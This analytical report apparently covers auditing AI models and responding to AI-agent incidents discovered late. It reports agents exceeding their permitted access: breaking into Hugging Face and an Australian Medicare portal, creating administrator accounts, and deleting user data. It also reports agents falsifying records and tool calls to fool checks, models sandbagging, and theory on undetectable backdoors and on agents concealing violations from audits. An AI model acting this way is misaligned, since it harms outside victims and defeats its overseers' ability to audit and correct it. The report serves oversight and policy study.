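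Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a contractor can add such a backdoor to any model if the bank can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption too, so few experts would expect it to fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the bank can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. This assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The contractor can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, tampering only with the random numbers. However, the theorem covers only a simple kind of network with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. They proved a similar result for one other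 simple kind, under a different assumption. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights in these networks come from a known random distribution, which gives auditors a clear standard for an honest model. Nobody has such a standard for a large language model.

An auditor has an advantage after the backdoor has been used. In the lattice version, anyone who has one altered application and its original can work out how to alter any other. A bank that kept both could therefore find the backdoor after the fraud, even though it had no chance of finding it before. The version for input-output access doesn't have this weakness, but its designers didn't try to hide the backdoor from people who can read the weights.

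Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more basic weakness in the lattice version, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the contractor's, so the key gives the contractor no real advantage. They also proved a result for deep networks in which the key does give a large advantage, because its holder can find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

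Their backdoor is also hidden, up to a small error, from auditors with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the error is roughly √(m/n). Ignoring some smaller factors, this is 0.1 when n = 10,000 and m = 100. An auditor given one model, equally likely to be clean or backdoored, would then correctly guess which it was at most 55% of the time.

The theorem requires a first layer that is random and stays fixed during training, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Language models normally learn their first layer, so they don't meet the first requirement. Bogdanov and colleagues note that earlier researchers extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but with a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical. In that work, even the models without backdoors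 had to contain scrambled programs, which would look suspicious in a real model.

### Defences and their limits

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed training. This works if the contractor only provides computing power. It is much harder if the client is also paying for the contractor's expertise, because the client doesn't know what the training should look like.

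A client might instead train the finished model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a contractor can rewrite any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. The client can also add random noise to each input, which masks the contractor's small changes if the client knows roughly how small they are.

Attackers who can only tamper with the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who uses labelled examples to teach a model to recognise a secret trigger. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach the model, an auditor with 10,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a program that also recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a trigger that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

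Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger was a high number at one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models detected it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditors' models did so with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, both sides did no better than guessing.

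An auditor rarely has 10,000 examples, and after one incident there may be only one. With 100 triggers, the auditors' models scored only 51% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, to produce examples without the attacker's help. The tool worked for triggers made of up to eight required phrases, though it often needed more examples, and it mostly failed at ten. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

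A model doesn't need cryptography to mislead an auditor who sees only its behaviour. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) includes a proof that if a model can imitate a weaker one exactly, nobody can tell the two apart from behaviour alone. This is nearly true by definition, but it explains why auditors might want to change a model as well as question it. The proof doesn't rule out detection by retraining, which exposed the sandbagging models described earlier.

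### Several explanations of the same network

Even auditors with full access and an honest developer may find several explanations that fit the system equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports overwhelming evidence of this. Different parts of a network could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network's internal states, and one algorithm could match them in several places.

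A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. It decides whether to merge two library entries. One input is 1 if the surnames match and 0 if they don't, and a second input encodes dates of birth the same way. The network's only internal value, h, is the sum of the two inputs, and the network merges the entries when h is above 1.5.

| Surnames match | Birth dates match | h | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
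| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

One auditor concludes that the network counts matches and merges entries that have at least two. Another concludes that it starts from 2, subtracts 1 for each difference, and merges entries only when nothing differs. Both accounts predict every answer and every value of h. Both also correctly predict a merge if the auditors force h to 2.

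The difference between the two rules matters once the developer adds first names. The twins have the same surname and date of birth but different first names. A network that needs only two matches would still merge their entries, while one that merges only when nothing differs would keep them apart. Experiments on the existing network can't show which rule a larger network with first names would follow, because the existing one has no input for them. The developer would have to build the larger network and test it.

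*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses two responses. The first is for auditors to take a pragmatic view and require only that an explanation predict what the model does or help people change it. Both accounts of the tiny network meet that standard unless somebody wants to add first names. The second is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, which should eliminate some candidates.

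Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 illustrates why more tests help. The model's writing was consistent with either a sincere mistake about the internet or a biased argument, and only the replays made a sincere mistake a much less convincing explanation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a conjecture behind much interpretability research, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The conjecture is that when a network learns an algorithm that works on new cases, people can understand that algorithm. Even if this is true, it guarantees only that an understandable explanation exists, so auditors might still find several and have to choose between them.

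### When more audits lead to more concealment

So far the auditors have studied systems that don't react to them. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an economics working paper from October, Gans and Holden (2026) consider an agent that knows it may be audited. It can act as authorised, or break the rules and spend effort hiding the evidence. The operator chooses how often to audit and how large a penalty to build into the agent's training.

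More frequent audits make breaking the rules less attractive, but they also give any agent that still does so more reason to hide it. To deter an agent completely, the operator needs to audit often enough that no amount of concealment is worthwhile. In simplified notation, the condition is

p ≥ (g − k(c)) / (d(c) × S) for every level of concealment c.

Here p is the chance of an audit, g is what the agent gains by breaking the rules, k(c) is what the agent loses by concealing the violation, d(c) is the chance that an audit still detects it, and S is the penalty. Gans and Holden call the largest value of the right-hand side the deterrence threshold.

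In a made-up example, an agent gains 10 points by breaking the rules and loses 1,000 if caught. An audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. The agent can give up 4 points to hide the violation, which lowers the chance of detection to 10%.

| Chance of an audit | What pays best for the agent | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | breaking the rules openly | 0.4% |
| 2% | breaking the rules and hiding it | 0.2% |
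| above 6% | following the rules | no violation |

When the operator raises its audit rate from 0.5% to 2%, it catches half as many violations, although the agent breaks the rules just as often. Someone looking only at the number of cases found would think the agent's behavior had improved.

If the agent could erase the evidence completely for the same cost of 4, d(c) would be zero and the threshold infinite, so no penalty or number of audits would deter it. The operator would have to protect the evidence, raise the cost of concealment, or reduce what the agent gains, for example by giving it credit for stopping.

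Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every kind of agent in the model if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If agents can find out beforehand, larger penalties don't fully make up for rare audits, because an agent can misbehave when it knows it won't be audited.

Gans and Holden apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped earned nothing, and the worst penalty it expected for breaking the rules was disqualification, which also left it with nothing. Trying something forbidden was therefore never worse than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the small penalty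 and the scoring method, which was worth the agents' effort to investigate because it was fixed in advance.

The model's account of concealment fits that incident well, since agents falsified records to fool a check they expected. Its account of deterrence is harder to judge, because the paper is theoretical and assumes an agent that consistently weighs gains against penalties. Gans and Holden accept that a stated penalty need not change what an agent prefers. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope lost more than half of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. An agent whose behaviour changes that quickly may not respond to a distant penalty as the theoretical model predicts.

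### How far this applies to ordinary trained models

These theorems may seem remote from the failures that operators investigate. For now, poor tools and too little time hinder audits much more than the hardness of lattice problems does. The undetectable backdoors require a skilled trainer who wants to hide something, and most developers are trying to avoid hidden behaviour. When Gemma misdescribed the function called randomNum, researchers found the cause by renaming two parameters. Auditing tools also miss many behaviours that are not provably hard to detect.

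A model can contain things that nobody can find, even if nobody put them there. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every honestly built network that meets their conditions also has pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which no efficient search will find. Nobody has proved the same about language models, but an honest developer can't assume that a careful search would find every strange behaviour in its model.

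Operators also can't always tell whether they have an opponent. The library rents its model and knows little about who trained it. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and if AI agents take over more of the work of training new models, they will more often be in the position of the bank's contractor. The false tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts were easy to spot and much cruder than a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, but they show that agents sometimes try to mislead whoever checks their work.

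The theorems are a strong reason not to certify that a model from an untrusted source has no hidden behaviour. They matter less for explaining a particular accident, because auditors already have the input that caused it and can change that input and run the model again. A developer can make later audits easier by recording its training data and the source of its random numbers, since an auditor who has only the finished weights may be unable to tell whether anyone tampered with the data or the random numbers.

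## Responding to harm discovered late

An operator that finds an incident in its records has to act long before it fully understands the model that caused it. Security teams usually divide the work into detecting the incident, containing it, preserving the evidence, finding out how far the harm went, notifying the people affected, repairing the damage and learning from the incident. This sequence suits an intrusion that is still under way. It works less well when an AI agent finished its run months ago, because there may be nothing left to contain and the victims may have deleted the logs that would show what happened.

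### Stopping the agents and withdrawing the models

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym evaluation on 19 July 2026, too late to protect Hugging Face but while agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI, in the first hours of 20 July responders shut down six programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The company then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the research environment's outgoing connections and started rebuilding the compromised systems.

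Withdrawing the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed because it got little use. Researchers can copy and retrain a model, so an operator needs a complete list of the copies to be sure it has withdrawn them all.

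Agents can also leave behind things that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the server. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this. The longer an incident goes unnoticed, the more agents may leave behind, and the more places responders have to search.

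### Shutting a system down or keeping it for study

Wiping a compromised server can remove an intruder, but it destroys any evidence that nobody has copied. OpenAI saved some evidence first. It preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, and later saved the files that agents had left with an outside service before removing them from public view.

Responders can usually reduce the conflict between stopping harm and preserving evidence by cutting the network connection first. The agent can then no longer harm outsiders, and the contents of the machine's memory and disks stay in place, so responders can copy them before wiping anything. The European Union's AI Act also sets an order for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. After a serious incident, they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation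 of the causes.

Security teams sometimes leave intruders alone for a while to learn what they want. Operators of AI agents have less reason to do this, because they can read the transcript and resample the model afterwards. Leaving the agents running can also be harmful. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders allowed an evaluation to continue, and an evaluation of the same kind led to the break-in two weeks later.

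Auditors can resample a model only if they are allowed to run it. OpenAI preserved the evidence by moving the weights to restricted storage, but it stopped all use of the main model five days before METR and Redwood Research first visited, so they couldn't resample it.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful with a model that had just led a break-in. But a replay can be much safer than the original run. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack with another model inventing the tool results, so the commands never reached a real computer. An operator could keep a withdrawn model on a sealed machine for replays and let approved investigators use it. Somebody could still steal the weights, and the operator would have to pay for the machine and its security.

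### When victims no longer have their own logs

A transcript shows what an agent sent to a victim's server and what came back, while the victim's logs show what the server did in response and whether anyone else got in through the same vulnerability. If the operator notifies the victim too late, those logs may already have been deleted. The table compares real delays with three invented log retention periods.

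| Incident | Operator told the victim after | 30-day logs | 90-day logs | 180-day logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days | available | available | available |
| Australian health portal | 84 days | gone | available for 6 more days | available |
| Anthropic's earliest April incident | 88 to 117 days | gone | probably gone | available |
| Anthropic's January incident | at least 6 months | gone | gone | gone |

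A victim that has lost its logs has to rely on the account of the company whose AI agent broke in. Even if that company is honest, it may not know whether a criminal used the same vulnerability a month earlier.

The second row also shows why operators shouldn't wait until they understand everything before contacting a victim. OpenAI had identified the Australian incident by day 54, so a victim that kept logs for 60 days would have lost them while OpenAI was working out the facts. In a first message, the operator could name the system and date and ask the victim to save its logs.

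In health care, missing logs can greatly increase the number of people an organisation has to notify. Aptible's blog post *Agentic AI security* argues that without detailed agent logs, an organisation has to assume the agent opened every record it could. If an agent could have opened 50,000 patient records and nobody can show which ones it opened, the organisation may have to notify all 50,000 patients. Aptible sells hosting to health firms, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

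### Finding out how far it went

OpenAI's account of the damage kept growing. It named Hugging Face on 21 July, and a week later revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter questioning its monitoring. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was then spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Its own models did much of the reading, using around 7,000 processors.

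The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that this review goes back to November 2025. One of the six cases OpenAI published in September dates from October 2025, so the review probably leaves out some earlier incidents.

Some victims would have had little chance of knowing what had happened to them. On 25 and 26 May, an OpenAI agent looking for photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reports that it failed and then flooded the university's server with requests. A technician who noticed a slow server would probably have blamed ordinary automated traffic. Transluce identified the episode, and OpenAI said it had contacted the university.

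### A government health agency

The Australian case shows how much time can pass after an operator learns of a breach. In June, OpenAI's agent got into a Services Australia portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records.

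Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI emailed its report to a public address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

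About 93 days passed between the breach and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it, the last 9 of them after the news had reached the government. After finding the breach, OpenAI could easily have shortened the rest of the delay by phoning someone senior. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister even met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email.

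Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The wait doesn't seem to have made the notification accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Because of the email, Services Australia could have left stolen passwords in use. Kwon now says it is better to inform people with partial information. That seems right, provided the operator marks what it hasn't checked and sends corrections quickly.

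Security researchers have questioned whether the agent needed to hack anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived versions of the site openly directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI later said that the agent had run commands and written files on a server, which weakens the objection because these actions go well beyond opening an unprotected page. The logs would still help show how much the portal was at fault.

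Staff can fix the vulnerability, delete the files the agent wrote and change the credentials. They can't undo the fact that OpenAI's systems read the internal files, although OpenAI can delete its copies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor.

OpenAI appears to have handled later cases better. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

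### Cloud services and finance

People notice quickly when an agent damages something they are using. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a service that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the December outage affected one service in one part of mainland China, and blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions rather than the AI.

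The harm was easy to find, but its cause is disputed. The two explanations, that the permissions allowed the deletion and that the tool chose to delete, can both be true. Amazon could undo the damage because engineers can rebuild an environment from its stored configuration.

Deleted data can become harder to recover the longer the deletion goes unnoticed. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. A user who notices the same day can restore the previous night's backup. If the agent deletes only a few records and nobody notices for three months, every backup the user still has may date from after the deletion.

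In finance, even a quick discovery can come too late to prevent large losses. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital's faulty trading software, which was not an AI agent, sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every trade involved another party, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

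Knight's staff tried to contain the problem before they understood it, and made the losses worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it was working properly. Before the market opened, the firm had received 97 automated emails pointing to the error, but nobody acted on them. An operator that can't quickly identify the faulty part may do better to stop everything, even though that has drawbacks too.

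### What the law requires, and when the clock starts

Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. The rules also differ on what counts as learning of one.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under that wording, OpenAI's reporting period for the Hugging Face break-in would have started on about 20 July, even though its staff had been reading alerts about the same agents since June.

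The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 if somebody has died, and within 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

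California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, a break-in that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Both laws require developers to report to the state, but this does not guarantee that victims will be told.

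Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, an organisation must notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. The law treats the breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. An organisation that ignores its own alarms can therefore miss the deadline before it acknowledges the breach.

| Rule | Main deadline | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
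|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | 2 to 15 days under the code | learning that the model was involved | in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | becoming aware of the incident | postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | discovering the incident | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | determining that it occurred | due in January 2027 |
| HIPAA | 60 days | when a diligent organisation would have known | in force |

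A shorter deadline would have helped Australia only a little. Under a 72-hour rule that started when OpenAI identified the incident, the company would have reported on day 57 instead of day 84, but it would still have taken 54 days to identify the incident.

Deadlines that start with discovery can also discourage companies from looking. A company that reviews 50 petabytes of old records will find incidents it has to report, while a competitor that deletes its records will find none. HIPAA's test reduces the advantage of not looking, but someone has to decide what a diligent AI company would have noticed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian intrusion and alerted staff. A regulator could treat this as evidence that OpenAI should have known in June, and OpenAI could fairly reply that it built the monitoring with hindsight.

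Australia has not settled these questions. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. But the underlying recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

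### How long operators must keep records

Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Australian breach and Anthropic's April incidents, but might not have been for Anthropic's January incident, which the company found after six to eight months. Under the code of practice, developers of the most powerful models keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this helps only once they have recognised the incident. SB 53 sets no comparable minimum for keeping agents' logs.

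Keeping everything for longer costs money, and transcripts can contain personal data that a company has good reason to delete. One compromise is to keep full transcripts for a shorter period and, for several years, a smaller record of which model ran, when, and which outside systems it contacted. Once the full transcripts are deleted, an auditor could still tell a victim whether the company's agents had contacted the victim's server on a particular night, but could no longer resample the run.

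### Faster reactions inside the company

OpenAI now aims to notify its own security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something worrying. A separate 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm begins after that notification. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert. The notification target covers only employees, so a company could meet it every time and still tell victims months later.

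These rules depend on people interpreting alerts correctly. OpenAI's reviewers have misread some before. A rule requiring staff to pause when unsure does little if they are mistakenly confident that nothing happened.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for telling the public about unexpected model behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets deadlines only for the cases where delay matters least. Complex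 investigations need more time, but OpenAI could still commit to publishing the basic facts by a fixed date and adding the causes later.

### Independent investigations

Companies have reasons to stop an inquiry once they have a cause they can fix. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) criticises an earlier OpenAI report in terms of verification and validation, the engineering work of checking that a system meets its requirements. OpenAI's published rules already said that its models should ask the user before certain risky actions. The model broke that rule, existing tests did not catch it, and OpenAI's public account never mentioned the rule. The post argues that in safety engineering this is a classic sign of a faulty process. Retraining the model may fix the behaviour without explaining why the tests missed it.

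METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

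Investigating harm discovered late requires much more access than investigators usually get. METR asks for permission to run every model involved, interview staff, see complete transcripts and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, it suggests retraining models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes publishing narrower findings first.

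Retraining a large model even once can be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only the last part of training. They may also find no single cause. Even with full access to its own model and training data, Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to one source. This is a reason to expect less from each investigation, but an outsider could at least check whether a company had examined the obvious possible causes.

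Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set up internal safety teams, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Checking whether a company has good controls is also a different job from investigating a particular failure, and a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

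An investigator with legal powers would not depend on the company's consent. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony after a plane crash. It looks for causes so that others can avoid the same accident, and leaves blame to the courts. Federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to dispute the wording.

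The comparison has limits. An airliner crash is obvious, but even an investigator with full legal powers could not have opened an inquiry into the Australian breach in July 2026, because nobody knew about it. Crash investigations also often take more than a year, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. Aviation's rules on flight recorders might be more useful here. Airliners must carry them, and regulators decide what they record, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it.

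Criminal penalties could make investigations harder. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says it could apply to a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions and whose model then did something harmful. The threat might make companies more careful, but engineers who fear prosecution will be less willing to tell an investigator what they saw and ignored. According to Head Topics, companies that report incidents in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. If that protection covered only incidents a company already knew about, it would give companies little reason to search old transcripts for more.
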